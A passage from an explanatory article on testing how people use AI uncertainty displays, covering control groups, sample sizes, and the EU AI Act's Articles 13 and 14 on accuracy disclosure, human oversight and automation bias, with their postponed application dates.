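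It also helps to include a group that sees the same uncertainty estimates shuffled among the cases. If people do just as well with shuffled estimates as with real ones, they are not using the information the estimates give about individual cases. They may be taking more care only because they see a warning, in which case a general warning would take less work to provide.

These tests need a lot of decisions. With 400 separate decisions for each display, the margin of error on the 7.5-point gap between A and B would be about 6 points either way. Reliably detecting a 3-point difference would take roughly 3,400 decisions for each display. It would take more if each participant makes many of them, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. A single clinic can't easily collect that many, but a supplier with many customers could.

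### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or score people's creditworthiness. Two of its articles are directly relevant to uncertainty.

Article 13 requires the supplier to provide instructions that help users interpret the system's output. The instructions must include the level of accuracy users can expect, how the supplier measured it, and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

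Article 14 requires a design that allows people to oversee the system effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

Neither article explicitly requires an uncertainty estimate for each case, so a supplier might satisfy Article 13 with a single overall accuracy figure. Article 14 mentions automation bias but not the opposite error, automation neglect. A supplier who tested only for automation bias would choose display B.

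These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Because the dates have already moved once, suppliers and buyers should check the current text of the Act.
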